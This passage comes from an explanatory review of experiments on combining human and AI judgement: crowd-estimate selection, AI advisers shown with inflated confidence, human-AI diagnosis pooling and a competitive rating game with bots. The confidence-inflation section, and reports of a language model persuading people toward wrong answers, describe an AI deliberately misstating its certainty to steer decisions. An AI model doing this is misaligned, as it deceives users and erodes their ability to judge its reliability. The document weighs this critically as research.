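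A pilot experiment showed that a small technical choice can reverse the effect. The pilot calculated its shifted target with a different formula, and it selected the answers closest to each target on the ordinary number scale instead of the logarithmic one. Jayles and Kurvers illustrate the problem with twelve answers from 1 to 100 billion, each ten times the last. Someone who answered 10,000 should see 100,000, 1 million and 10 million, the other answers closest to the median on the logarithmic scale. On the ordinary scale, the closest are 100, 1,000 and 100,000. The pilot therefore favoured low answers, and in some conditions it moved people's second estimates away from the truth.

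The students knew that they would see other participants' answers, but not that an algorithm had selected some of those answers for being high. In an earlier experiment, some of the same researchers showed people deliberately false answers, which also required the researchers to know the correct answers. *Crowd control* presents its method as a way to avoid such deception. Each number is genuine, but a person who takes three selected answers for a fair sample gets a false picture of what the group thinks.

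The selection also made the answers people saw more alike, and people gave more weight to answers that were close together. Agreement between independent people often indicates accuracy, but here the algorithm had produced much of it. Some of the method's influence may therefore depend on people not knowing about the selection. If they knew, they might discount the answers they saw. They might also have already raised their own estimates, and the algorithm would then correct the same error twice.

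### Later attempts

Later researchers have looked for selection rules that do not need a known slope. The University of Pittsburgh (2021) describes an algorithm called Polarize, which changed who communicated with whom in groups making numerical predictions. The groups became more accurate, but no more accurate than a control group, so the improvement could not be attributed to the algorithm. Burton, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) continued this work in *Algorithmically Mediating Communication to Enhance Collective Decision-making in Online Social Networks*. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* suggests that, with enough data, machine learning could predict which person should see whose answer.

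A more recent experiment, reported in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, tested a social media feed that prioritised posts likely to make the group's judgements more accurate. People who used it judged facts more accurately than people whose feeds were random or ranked by engagement. Choosing content for its effect on collective accuracy has thus worked outside numerical estimation tasks, but the experiment did not test the 0.9 correction. A fixed correction may not transfer, because *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* reports that the benefit of seeing others' answers depends on how the first estimates are spread.

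Another remedy changes the question rather than the selection of answers. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* examines groups that break a problem into parts before estimating. With this approach, the designer does not need to know in advance which way people err. If the 0.9 pattern also held for the parts, the benefit would depend on how the group divided the problem. Splitting 10,000 into 100 × 100 would not help, because multiplying two typical answers of about 63 gives the same 3,980. Adding up estimates for ten groups of 1,000 would give about 5,010.

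## Advice that overstates its confidence

The algorithm in *Crowd control* compensated for a shared bias by choosing which genuine answers people saw. A designer can also alter the information itself. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this in groups of one person and one AI adviser. Because people often make too little use of good advice, the researchers displayed the adviser as more confident than its record justified. People who saw the inflated figures gave more accurate final answers.

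### Calibration and the four tasks

An adviser is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct. To measure miscalibration, researchers group the answers by stated confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and average the gaps. For the advice in this study, the average gap was 0.074, or about 7 percentage points, before any inflation of the stated confidence.

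Each participant answered 32 two-choice questions on one of four tasks: identifying the period of a painting, identifying the US city in a photograph, judging whether an online comment was sarcastic, or judging whether a person in census data had a high income. They answered on a slider that ran from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other. A marker then showed the advice on the same slider, and they could adjust their answer. They knew that the advice was about 80% accurate but never learned whether a particular answer was right.

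The "AI" advice was the average of answers from earlier participants who had worked alone, not the output of an AI model. It therefore showed low confidence on hard questions and high confidence on easy ones. A trained model might be confidently wrong where people find the answer obvious, and the experiments do not show how people would react to that.

### Whether people move, and how far

The human model has two stages, which *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2021) had proposed a year earlier. People first decide whether to change their answer (the activation stage), and if they do, they decide how much to change it (the integration stage). The earlier study gave people identical advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human. The label affected how often people changed their answers, but not how much they changed them.

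To fit the model, Vodrahalli and colleagues used 7,871 answers from 246 people:

| Task | People | Answers that moved | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 68 | 52% | 63.7% | 75.5% |
| Cities | 79 | 56% | 70.7% | 77.1% |
| Sarcasm | 49 | 35% | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Income | 50 | 48% | 70.1% | 73.6% |

One small neural network predicts whether a person will change their answer after receiving advice, and another predicts the size of the change. Both take as input the person's first answer, the advice and personal details such as age and education. The second network explained 73% of the variation in the size of the change among people who were not in its training data.

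People are sometimes right to keep their own answer, but they reject good advice too often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which people overrode an AI in 30.5% of trials, although it was right 75% of the time. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%. Even if they gave the right answer every time they rejected incorrect advice, they were right in about 64% of trials, 11 percentage points less than if they had always followed the AI.

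### Inflating the number

The method changes the displayed confidence but never the recommended answer. Let p be the adviser's true confidence in its recommendation, which is at least 50%, and let A = ln(p/(1 − p)) be the logarithm of the odds. The person sees

displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(αA + β))

With α = 1 and β = 0, the display is accurate. Raising α stretches the scale, which has little effect when confidence is near 50%. Raising β multiplies all the odds by the same factor, so even advice with confidence near 50% looks fairly certain. If α = 1 and β = 1, a true confidence of 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1, becomes odds of 1.5 × 2.72 = 4.08 to 1, and the person sees 80%.

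| True confidence | Displayed with α = 2, β = 0 | Displayed with α = 1, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 74% |
| 60% | 69% | 80% |
| 75% | 90% | 89% |
| 90% | 99% | 96% |

These values of α and β are only illustrations. The researchers found theirs by passing altered advice through the human model and minimising the logarithmic loss of the predicted final answers, a score that heavily penalises confident errors. The fitted values are a best response to that model, and the same pair is used for everybody. The fitted β was large, which suggests that hesitant advice is of little use because it does not lead people to change their answers.

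A simplified version of their theory shows why inflating an adviser's stated confidence can help, even on a score that penalises overconfidence. Suppose that on some set of questions a person is 70% sure and right 70% of the time, while the adviser is 75% sure and right 75% of the time. The person adopts advice only if its stated confidence is more than 10 points above their own, so they ignore the advice when it is shown with 75% confidence but adopt it when it is shown with just over 80%. Adopting it raises their accuracy to 75% and lowers their average loss from 0.611 to 0.570, although it leaves them overconfident. If the adviser is right less than about 72% of the time, inflation increases the average loss, because the harm from added overconfidence outweighs the benefit of extra correct answers.

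### What changed in the experiments

For the main test, the researchers recruited 50 new people in the United States for each task and randomly showed them either the original or the inflated confidence. They dropped the small random changes they had made to the advice in the first round, and its accuracy was 90% for paintings, 87% for cities and 78% for the other two tasks. Inflation improved accuracy and confidence in nearly all the tasks, most where the advice was best. In Britain, with 50 people per task, it raised final accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. Across both countries, the accuracy gain was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009).

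The evidence for higher confidence was much stronger but less informative. The study counts confidence as positive when an answer is right and negative when it is wrong. Someone who gets 80% of questions right and is equally sure of every answer therefore scores 0.6 times their confidence level. Raising that level from 0.5 to 0.8 lifts the score from 0.30 to 0.48, even if every answer stays the same. Any display that makes people surer will look like an improvement as long as they are right more than half the time.

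A further test on paintings, with 23 to 28 people per group, included two displays that showed the same confidence for every question:

| Display | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Confidence score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 69.0% | 79.2% | 0.33, 0.44 |
| Inflated by the formula | 69.9% | 82.7% | 0.35, 0.57 |
| Always close to certain | 70.3% | 81.5% | 0.37, 0.56 |
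| Always halfway to certain | 63.2% | 79.8% | 0.19, 0.39 |

The formula did little better than a display that always showed near-certainty, so people seem to have gained little from the differences in confidence that the formula preserved. Because the advice was 90% accurate, anyone who copied every recommendation would have beaten all four groups.

### When the advice is wrong or only slightly better

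The display also inflates the confidence of wrong recommendations. If it shows 80% when the true figure is 60%, then 40 of every 100 such recommendations are wrong, but a reader who trusts the display would expect only 20. The human model also predicts that people are most likely to change their responses when the advice is confident and wrong. Most first answers are correct, so wrong advice usually contradicts them, and people react more strongly to contradiction than to agreement.

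The researchers simulated what would happen with better and worse advice while holding the display formula and the human model fixed:

| Accuracy of the advice | Change in final accuracy | Change in confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | +3.1 points | +0.131 |
| 79% | +1.9 points | +0.114 |
| 75% | +0.7 points | +0.097 |

When the advice gets worse, people lose most of the accuracy gain but keep most of the added confidence. If the trend continued, the accuracy gain would reach zero when the advice was about 73% accurate, close to what people achieved alone on the easier tasks. If a designer inflates an adviser's confidence and the adviser's accuracy later drops, people could end up more confident without being more accurate.

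*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested advice on 184 people solving logic puzzles. Advice improved their accuracy by 20 points when it gave right answers with high confidence and wrong answers with low confidence, but by only 2 points when this pairing was reversed. Inflating confidence is milder than reversing it because the order of the confidence values stays the same, but it still makes wrong answers look more certain.

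People also do not always defer to confident advice. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge whether written statements were true with the help of a supposed lie detector. People departed further from its more confident verdicts, especially verdicts that someone had lied. Overstating the detector's confidence would probably have made people follow it less.

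### The honesty objection

Even where inflation improves decisions, there is an argument against it:

1. A displayed confidence of 80% leads people to believe that the adviser is right in about 80% of such cases.
2. The designer knows that the true figure is lower.
3. The designer displays the higher figure because the false belief will change what people decide.
4. To give people a false belief on purpose, in order to change their decisions, is to deceive them, even for their own good, unless they have agreed to it.

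Inflating confidence therefore deceives anyone who has not agreed to it. Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that in their experiments "the AI can mislead the user". They do not propose the method for practical use, though they argue that it could become usable with an accurate enough model of human behaviour. But a better model would only make the false belief more effective, so it would not refute any of the four premises.

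They also describe the inflated number as a nudge for people who do not fully take in what 70% means. The training objective gives this some support, since logarithmic loss is lowest when a person's final confidence matches the truth. On this view, the designer misstates one number to give the person a more accurate belief about the painting or the city. But the person also forms a false belief about the adviser, and may rely on it elsewhere, for example when deciding whether to get a second opinion. The same optimisation would also work with a different goal. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, warn that when the designer has its own interests, adjusted confidence could steer people into choices that harm them.

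Overstating an adviser's confidence improves decisions only when the adviser is much better than the person, so the defence that people would rather be right than see an exact number applies only in those cases. Li and colleagues asked 126 people to recognise cities with help from an AI that was 70% accurate, when people alone managed 65%. Advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points when the displayed confidence was calibrated, but by only 7.2 points when it averaged 80%, because people accepted more wrong advice. Where the adviser is much better, as with the paintings, accuracy alone would justify leaving the decision to the adviser. Any reason to keep the person in charge, such as responsibility for the outcome, is also a reason to give them accurate information.

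**Disclosure.** The designer could tell people that the numbers are too high, which would remove the deception. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues did so and also let people check their answers on ten practice questions. The share who recognised the overconfidence rose from 26% to 74%. But people now adopted the AI's advice only 46% of the time, compared with 59% for a calibrated AI introduced in the same way, and their accuracy improved by 8.0 points instead of 12.5. They had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its confidence, although the answers were as good as before. Disclosed inflation therefore increased the underuse that inflation is meant to reduce. Hidden inflation had not helped in this task, so the experiment can't measure how much of a gain disclosure would remove. If the designer also published α and β, a careful reader could convert the 80% back into 60% and would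 then underuse the advice as before.

### Whether the gain survives repeated use

People can learn to make this conversion without being told. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge from its stated confidence alone whether an AI was right, with the correct answer shown after each of 50 trials. They describe a person's reading of the display as

perceived log-odds = b + w × displayed log-odds

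where b is baseline trust and w is sensitivity to the stated confidence. This has the same form as the inflation formula, so a person can undo the inflation exactly by learning w = 1/α and b = −β/α. With the overconfident AI, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted fell from 62% to 19%. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 87%. For people whose AI was not overconfident, it rose from 62% to 86%. The inflated display was therefore worse at the start and no better at the end. A designer who wanted to keep the effect would have to keep raising β, as with the agent in the jar example that had to overstate its estimate fivefold.

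This learning depended on immediate feedback, which many real decisions do not provide. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed reasoning questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When people learned the correct answers, a model with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time, and a model that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the always-wrong model still persuaded them 48% of the time. Overstating confidence is therefore most likely to keep working where people cannot detect it, and those people would also not notice if the advice became worse.

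The bias may not be stable either. Jones and colleagues found that reliance on language models started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. In one experiment, people followed these models 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. An agent tuned to overcome people's reluctance to follow a marker on a slider would increase reliance among people who already trust a chatbot too much.

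### Honest ways to reduce underuse

Teaching people to read calibrated confidence avoids the objection. Li and Steyvers's results suggest that this can work quickly if people get feedback, though their participants had no opinions of their own to weigh against the AI's. Another approach is to correct people's confidence in themselves, because people who are sure of their first answer are less likely to change it. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Are You Really Sure?* that such training improved the joint performance of people and AI and made people's reliance on the AI more rational in some respects.

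Learning is harder when people have to combine two confidence levels. Someone who distinguishes 4 levels of their own confidence and sees 12 levels of the AI's may have to learn what to do in each of 48 combinations. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proves that the task becomes simpler if an outcome is always at least as likely when both the person and the AI are more confident of it. The person then needs to learn only 4 thresholds for the AI's confidence, one for each level of their own, instead of 48 separate rules.

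Calibration does not guarantee this property, because a confidence figure that is right on average can be wrong in cases where a particular person is unsure. A designer can tailor the AI's confidence to its users and keep it true by adjusting it to be accurate within each group of cases where people feel similarly sure. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested this adjustment with 703 people who guessed the colour of a card drawn from a partly visible pile. With the adjustment, people made the better guess about 2 percentage points more often.

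## Medical diagnosis: the value of an agent that errs differently

An adviser that makes the same mistakes as the person it advises is of little use to them, even if it is perfectly calibrated. An imitation agent is close to this kind of adviser, because the better it copies a person, the more of that person's errors it repeats.

### Two judges and their shared errors

Suppose that two judges estimate the same quantity and the group's answer is the average of their estimates. Their errors, e₁ and e₂, average zero over many cases and have variances v₁ and v₂. The group's error is (e₁ + e₂)/2, and its square is (e₁² + e₂² + 2e₁e₂)/4. Over many cases, the first two terms average v₁ and v₂. The product e₁e₂ averages r√(v₁v₂), where r is the error correlation, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always rise and fall together. Therefore

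group variance = (v₁ + v₂ + 2r√(v₁v₂)) / 4

In the table, a person with an error variance of 4 works with three different agents.

| Agent | Agent's variance | r | Group variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close copy of the person | 4 | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| Equally accurate, errs differently | 4 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Less accurate, unrelated errors | 6 | 0 | 2.5 |

The close copy improves on the person alone by only 5%, while the less accurate agent does so by more than a third. An agent whose errors were unrelated to the person's would help as long as its variance stayed below 12, three times the person's.

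Shared errors make real groups less accurate too. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports on simulated committees built from the answers of people who diagnosed cancer without AI. Majority voting raised accuracy from 67.8% to 70.5%, but accuracy would have reached 75.6% if the members' errors had been unrelated.

Many diagnoses are choices between categories, which cannot be averaged. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) point out in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that if two judges answer a yes-or-no question and toss a coin when they disagree, their joint accuracy is the average of their separate accuracies. Judges who are right 80% and 70% of the time reach 75% together, however different their errors are. To do better, they need some indication of who is right when they disagree. Ranked lists of possible diagnoses, stated confidence or a third judge can provide it.

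### Pooling ranked diagnoses

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used ranked lists of diagnoses. Its 2,133 written cases came from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals practise on patient histories and test results. There, 3,669 physicians, more than half of them still in specialist training, had submitted 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed five diagnoses for each of the same cases.

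Software first matched every diagnosis to a standard medical code, so that synonyms counted as the same disease. A diagnosis in first place received 1 point, one in second place 1/2, one in third place 1/3 and so on. The team multiplied these points by a weight for the source's accuracy. They learned the weights from one fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. All physicians shared one weight, because many had answered only a few cases.

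Suppose a physician and two models have equal weight, and each ranks a different disease first but sarcoidosis second. Sarcoidosis gets half a point from each, or 1.5 in total, while each of the other diseases gets 1, so the group's first choice is a disease that no member ranked first.

Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, and the five combined beat 85% of physicians. Adding a single physician's list still improved the combination and every individual model, with the largest gain for the weakest model and the smallest for the strongest. Adding a model also improved both individual physicians and groups of physicians in nearly all comparisons. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, generally helped a little. Adding one of the two best models helped a group more than adding another physician. The article plots these gains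 but does not state them in percentage points.

Zöller and colleagues attribute the gains to physicians and models making different errors. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In 30% to 38% of those cases, an individual physician had listed it, usually in first place. Physicians missed the right diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models listed it in 31% to 51% of those.

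Physicians and models tended to miss the same cases. Going by the percentages, the physician and the model that missed least often both missed the diagnosis in about 24% of cases, compared with 17% if their misses had been unrelated, which is an error correlation of about 0.3. But when both were wrong, they seldom named the same wrong disease, whereas two models did so more often. Wrong answers were therefore spread over many diseases, while correct answers added up behind a single diagnosis.

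The platform's editors choose cases partly for their educational value, so very common and very rare conditions may be underrepresented. Zöller and colleagues regard their gains as an upper bound on what clinics could expect.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

A simpler method needs no weights and no record of past accuracy. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, describe it for questions with two possible answers:

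1. One person and the machine each decide without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person decides.

The result is right whenever at least two of the three would have been right. If each person is right with probability p and the machine with probability m, and their errors are unrelated, then

accuracy = p² + 2p(1 − p)m

people consulted = 1 + p(1 − m) + m(1 − p)

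With p = 0.7 and m = 0.8, the tree is right 82.6% of the time and consults 1.38 people on average. A majority vote among three people, with the third consulted only when the first two disagree, is right 78.4% of the time and consults 2.42 on average. The tree is also more accurate than the machine alone, which is right 80% of the time, but it loses this advantage once the machine's accuracy passes about 84.5%, because the people then overrule the machine too often.

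To study correlated errors, Berger and colleagues let the machine and the other people copy the first person's answer in some share of cases, while keeping everyone's overall accuracy fixed. Their formulas give these results for the same example:

| Who copies the first person half the time | Three people | Tree | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 78.4% | 82.6% | 80% |
| The other people | 72.1% | 76.3% | 80% |
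| The other people and the machine | 72.1% | 74.2% | 80% |

When people tend to make the same mistakes, the tiebreaker often repeats the first person's mistake. The tree loses half of its remaining advantage over the human vote if the machine tends to make those mistakes too. Training a machine to reproduce human diagnoses would therefore move the tree's result towards the one in the last row.

The team then applied the tree to six existing data sets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, criminal rearrest and geopolitical forecasting. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than the three-person vote and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. The largest gain came from close-up images of skin lesions, which 157 dermatologists had classified. In five of the six data sets, people's decisions resembled one another's more than they resembled the machine's. But the machine alone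 was more accurate than the tree in all six.

Berger and colleagues defend the tree by arguing that law and ethics often require a person to approve the decision. The tree also lets a hospital choose which errors to avoid. If the machine labels every lesion malignant, one dermatologist's suspicion is enough for a positive result. If it labels every lesion benign, both dermatologists have to agree on cancer. The machine can also be set between these extremes.

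### When a person has the last word

The best-known evidence against combining people and AI is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, in medicine and many other fields. It measures effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23).

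The average conceals two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same procedure on different tasks:

| Task | People | AI | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
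| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suggest that only people who are good at a task can tell when the AI is wrong.

This is consistent with the results of Zöller and colleagues. In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person received the AI's output and then made the final decision. A fixed rule sets the machine's influence in advance for every case, whereas a person has to judge each piece of advice separately, and people often give their own view too much weight, as the estimation experiments found.

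Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the two arrangements directly on ten data sets with more than 41,000 human decisions, four of them medical. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten, by an average of 4.45 points. The difference arose where the first person and the AI disagreed:

| In 100 cases | People with advice choose correctly | Tiebreaker chooses correctly |
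|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong (21 cases) | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, person right (13 cases) | 80% | 47% |

People who received the AI's advice mostly kept their first answer, which helped when the AI was wrong. But the AI was more often right, so they diagnosed about 17.5 of the 34 disputed cases correctly, compared with 21 for the tree. The tiebreaker has no earlier answer to defend and has to judge only the case, not the AI's reliability.

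The tree brings in a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so part of its advantage may come from that extra opinion rather than from the fixed rule. The tree also depends on competent tiebreakers. People judging hotel reviews were right only 51% of the time, and on that task some forms of advice with explanations did better than the tree.

Fixed rules can also use confidence in place of a second person. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, built a statistical model that combines the predictions and confidence of people and image classifiers. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts this approach to language models and estimates the correlation between human and machine judgements from data, so the rule can account for shared errors.

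People might learn to use AI advice better if experiments gave them feedback on the correct answers. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions with such feedback. When people got both feedback and explanations of the AI's advice, the human–AI pair tended to outperform either one alone (g = 0.3, though the uncertainty range includes zero). With explanations but no feedback, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the pattern.

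### Training a model to cover human weaknesses

A designer can also train an AI to err differently from people, most obviously by giving more weight to cases that people find hard. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) shows why this can fail when a person makes the final decision. In the paper's model of human behaviour, people keep their own answer when they feel confident. When unsure, they follow the AI with a probability equal to its rate of agreement with them on the cases where they felt confident. If the AI contradicts them in 40% of those cases, they follow it only 60% of the time when they are unsure, even if its contradictions were correct.

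Several models were tested on images of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and dog breeds, which people often confuse. The human decisions were simulated from 4,644 real annotations. The simulated people alone were right 65.1% of the time.

| Model trained to | Model alone | Person with model |
|---|---|---|
| Be accurate on all images | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Agree with people where they are confident | 61.7% | 60.7% |
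| Be accurate where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Maximise the team's accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switch between the second and third models | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The model trained to agree with people, which is the closest to an imitation agent, made them less accurate than they were alone. People came to trust it on the objects and were then misled by its answers about the dogs. The model trained for accuracy on hard images was about as weak on its own as the first model, but it raised the team's accuracy by 5 points. Training for the team's result, which makes the model a best response to the human model, added almost another point.

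The switching system, which shows the answer of whichever specialist is more confident, produced the best team. But it was right 82.6% of the time by itself, and adding the simulated person lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. The researchers had also stopped training each component when it reached roughly human accuracy, to leave room for a human contribution. The experiment therefore supports training for complementary errors when the model is about as good as the person, but provides less evidence about models that are much better.

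*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) presents algorithms that need no model of human behaviour. They directly control how often the AI undermines a correct human answer and how often it fails to supply one that the person missed. In an experiment with online workers, a stricter target for the second error rate made people recover the right answer more often.

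### Do strong models still gain from people?

If the agent's errors have a variance of 1, the person's have a variance of 4, and the two are uncorrelated, the variance formula gives their plain average a variance of 1.25, which is worse than the agent alone. Giving the person only a fifth of the weight lowers the variance to 0.8. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the best weight for the person is about a tenth, and the variance is 0.96, barely better than the agent alone. At correlations of 0.5 or more, giving the person's answer any positive weight makes the result worse.

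Medical models now perform in this range on written cases. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which physicians scored 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), the clinical system Doctorina ranked the correct diagnosis first more often than each of the eight physicians it was compared with, by 6.7 to 46.7 percentage points.

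Newer models also make many of their remaining errors on questions where people cannot help. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* compares models with human candidates on 828 questions from Spanish specialty examinations in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. On 147 questions, the most common human answer was wrong. The models got 79.5% of these right and 96.2% of the others, so just over half of their errors were on those 147 questions. People could correct many of the other errors, but always following the most common human answer would also overturn about 117 correct model answers.

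On written cases, a typical physician can add little to a strong current model and is likely to make it less accurate if free to overrule it. The model still helps the physician, especially with unfamiliar conditions. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), AI assistance helped most with diseases that affect fewer than 1 in 100,000 people, although physicians sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with the AI's wrong one.

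Written cases also give the physician and the model the same information. A physician who examines the patient may notice something the model isn't told, and errors in an opinion based on separate evidence are more likely to be unrelated to the model's. If the physician gives that opinion before seeing the model's answer, the answer can't influence it.

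## A rating game that compares human-like and optimised bots

Physicians who pool their diagnoses all want the right answer. In other mixed groups the members compete, and honest information helps a rival. *Stigmergic influence of simple bots on human cooperation in digital environments* (2026) placed human-like and optimised bots in the same competitive game and measured how well people did alongside each kind. (Stigmergy is coordination through traces in shared surroundings, as when ants follow a scent trail.)

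### The game

Five players search the same 15-by-15 grid, in which each cell hides a value from 0 to 99. At least half of the cells hold 2 or less, only 13 of the 225 hold more than 50, and one holds 99. In each of 20 rounds, every player opens three cells to see their values and gives each one between 0 and 5 stars. The grid is then recoloured for everybody, with a cell becoming darker the larger its share of all the stars so far. Players cannot talk or see who rated what, so they communicate only through the colours.

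A player's score is the sum of the values of the cells they open, and they may reopen a good cell in every round. The highest possible score is 5,420, from opening the three best cells (worth 99, 86 and 86) 20 times each. The scores below are fractions of that maximum. Opening cells at random scores about 0.11.

Each person played at least ten games. In every set of five people, the one with the highest total earned €20, the second €15 and the others €10 each. Stars do not count towards the score of the player who gives them, so an honest rating mostly helps rivals, and a misleading one can lower their scores. Honest stars benefit the player who gives them only by marking good cells for that player's later visits.

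### Three human types

The bots build on an earlier study by the same team. Bassanetti, Cezera and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation and deception through stigmergic interactions in human groups*, fitted a straight line to each player's ratings:

stars = u₀ + u₁ × 5v/99

Here v is the cell's value. With u₀ = 0 and u₁ = 1, a worthless cell gets no stars and the best cell gets five. Players with a slope u₁ of at least 0.5 are collaborators, who give the best cell at least 2.5 stars more than a worthless one. Players with a slope below −0.5 are defectors, who rate good cells low and bad cells high. Everyone in between is neutral.

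| How the researchers paid | Collaborators | Neutrals | Defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount for everyone | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| By rank | 13% | 49% | 38% |

People in the rank-paid sessions understood how to rate usefully. Bassanetti and colleagues report that 71% rated like collaborators when they first played alone, guided only by their own marks. In groups, only 11% did so on average over their games.

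Even neutral ratings carry some information, because players keep reopening their best cells. If a player gives every cell three stars, a cell they open 15 times collects 45 stars and a cell they open once collects three.

The team used these observations to build a model of human players, with one rule for opening cells and another for rating them. After the first round, a simulated player reopens its best cell with a probability that rises with the cell's value. In the rank-paid version, the probability is about 0.44 for a value of 20, 0.76 for 40 and 1 for anything above 55. Similar rules cover its second- and third-best cells. Otherwise it looks for a new cell, choosing at random 69% of the time and favouring dark cells the rest of the time. All three types of player open cells by the same rule and differ only in the stars they give. Simulated groups with the human mix of types closely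 reproduced the scores of human groups.

### Four meanings of "optimised"

Bassanetti and colleagues then kept the form of the model and searched for the settings that best served four objectives. No people took part in these simulations.

| Objective | Behaviour that resulted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score of five identical agents | Strong collaborator | Score 0.67 |
| Own score, with four human-like agents | Gives no stars at all | Score 0.43 |
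| Own rank, against nine human-like agents in two groups | Defector | Average rank 4.57, against 5.5 by chance |
| Ratings that match the cells' values | Opens cells at random and rates them in proportion | Score 0.11 |

The same model became a collaborator, a free rider or a defector, depending on what the team maximised and who the other players were.

The first row shows the optimised bots from the 2026 experiment. They search until they find high values, then keep reopening those cells, and they give stars only to values above 50. When they look for a new cell, they almost always follow the colours. This works in a group of copies of the same bot, because every dark cell is then a good one.

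### How people scored with each kind of bot

The 2026 experiment had 185 participants in ten conditions. Seventy of them played in 14 all-human groups. Each of the other 115 played with four bots, in one of nine line-ups. Five line-ups covered every mix of collaborator and defector bots, from four collaborators to four defectors. These bots reproduced types from preliminary human games in 2017. Three line-ups used neutral bots, which opened cells as people do but gave every cell the same rating of one, three or five stars, depending on the line-up. The ninth line-up had four optimised bots.

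People sat five to a room, each playing a separate game with bots but believing they were playing with one another. The program made them wait for each other after every round so that nobody would notice the games were separate. A few suspected something was odd, but none said they thought they were playing with bots. The researchers told them about the bots afterwards.

| The four partners | Participants | Participant's mean score | Average value per opened cell |
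|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborator bots | 10 | 0.56 | 51 |
| Optimised bots | 20 | 0.48 | 43 |
| Neutral bots (three line-ups) | 30 | about 0.43 | 39 |
| Other people | 70 | 0.40 | 36 |
| Defector bots | 10 | 0.31 | 28 |

These scores are for the human participants only. The bots' scores rose and fell with the people's across the line-ups, but people tended to finish ahead of their bots. The team attributes this to people adjusting to their partners while the bots' rules stayed fixed. People relied more on dark cells when the ratings were reliable, and settled for lower values instead of continuing to search when defectors had spoiled the ratings.

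The separation matters because the team had tuned the optimised bots to raise the total of all five scores, only one of which is the person's. The table instead ranks the bots by their value to the person playing with them.

The comparison with all-human groups is also less reliable than the comparisons between bots. The bot sessions took place in May 2022, with students and researchers whose average age was 26. The all-human sessions took place in another laboratory in January 2023, with people whose average age was 20 and who first played two games alone. The smallest bot conditions had ten people, in two sessions of five. Everyone in a session searched the same grids, so an easy set of grids would have raised all five people's scores. The broad trend of scores rising as collaborators replaced defectors is based on 65 people across five line-ups, while the gap between 0.56 and 0.48 is based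 on 30 people.

### Which people to copy, and which partners to optimise for

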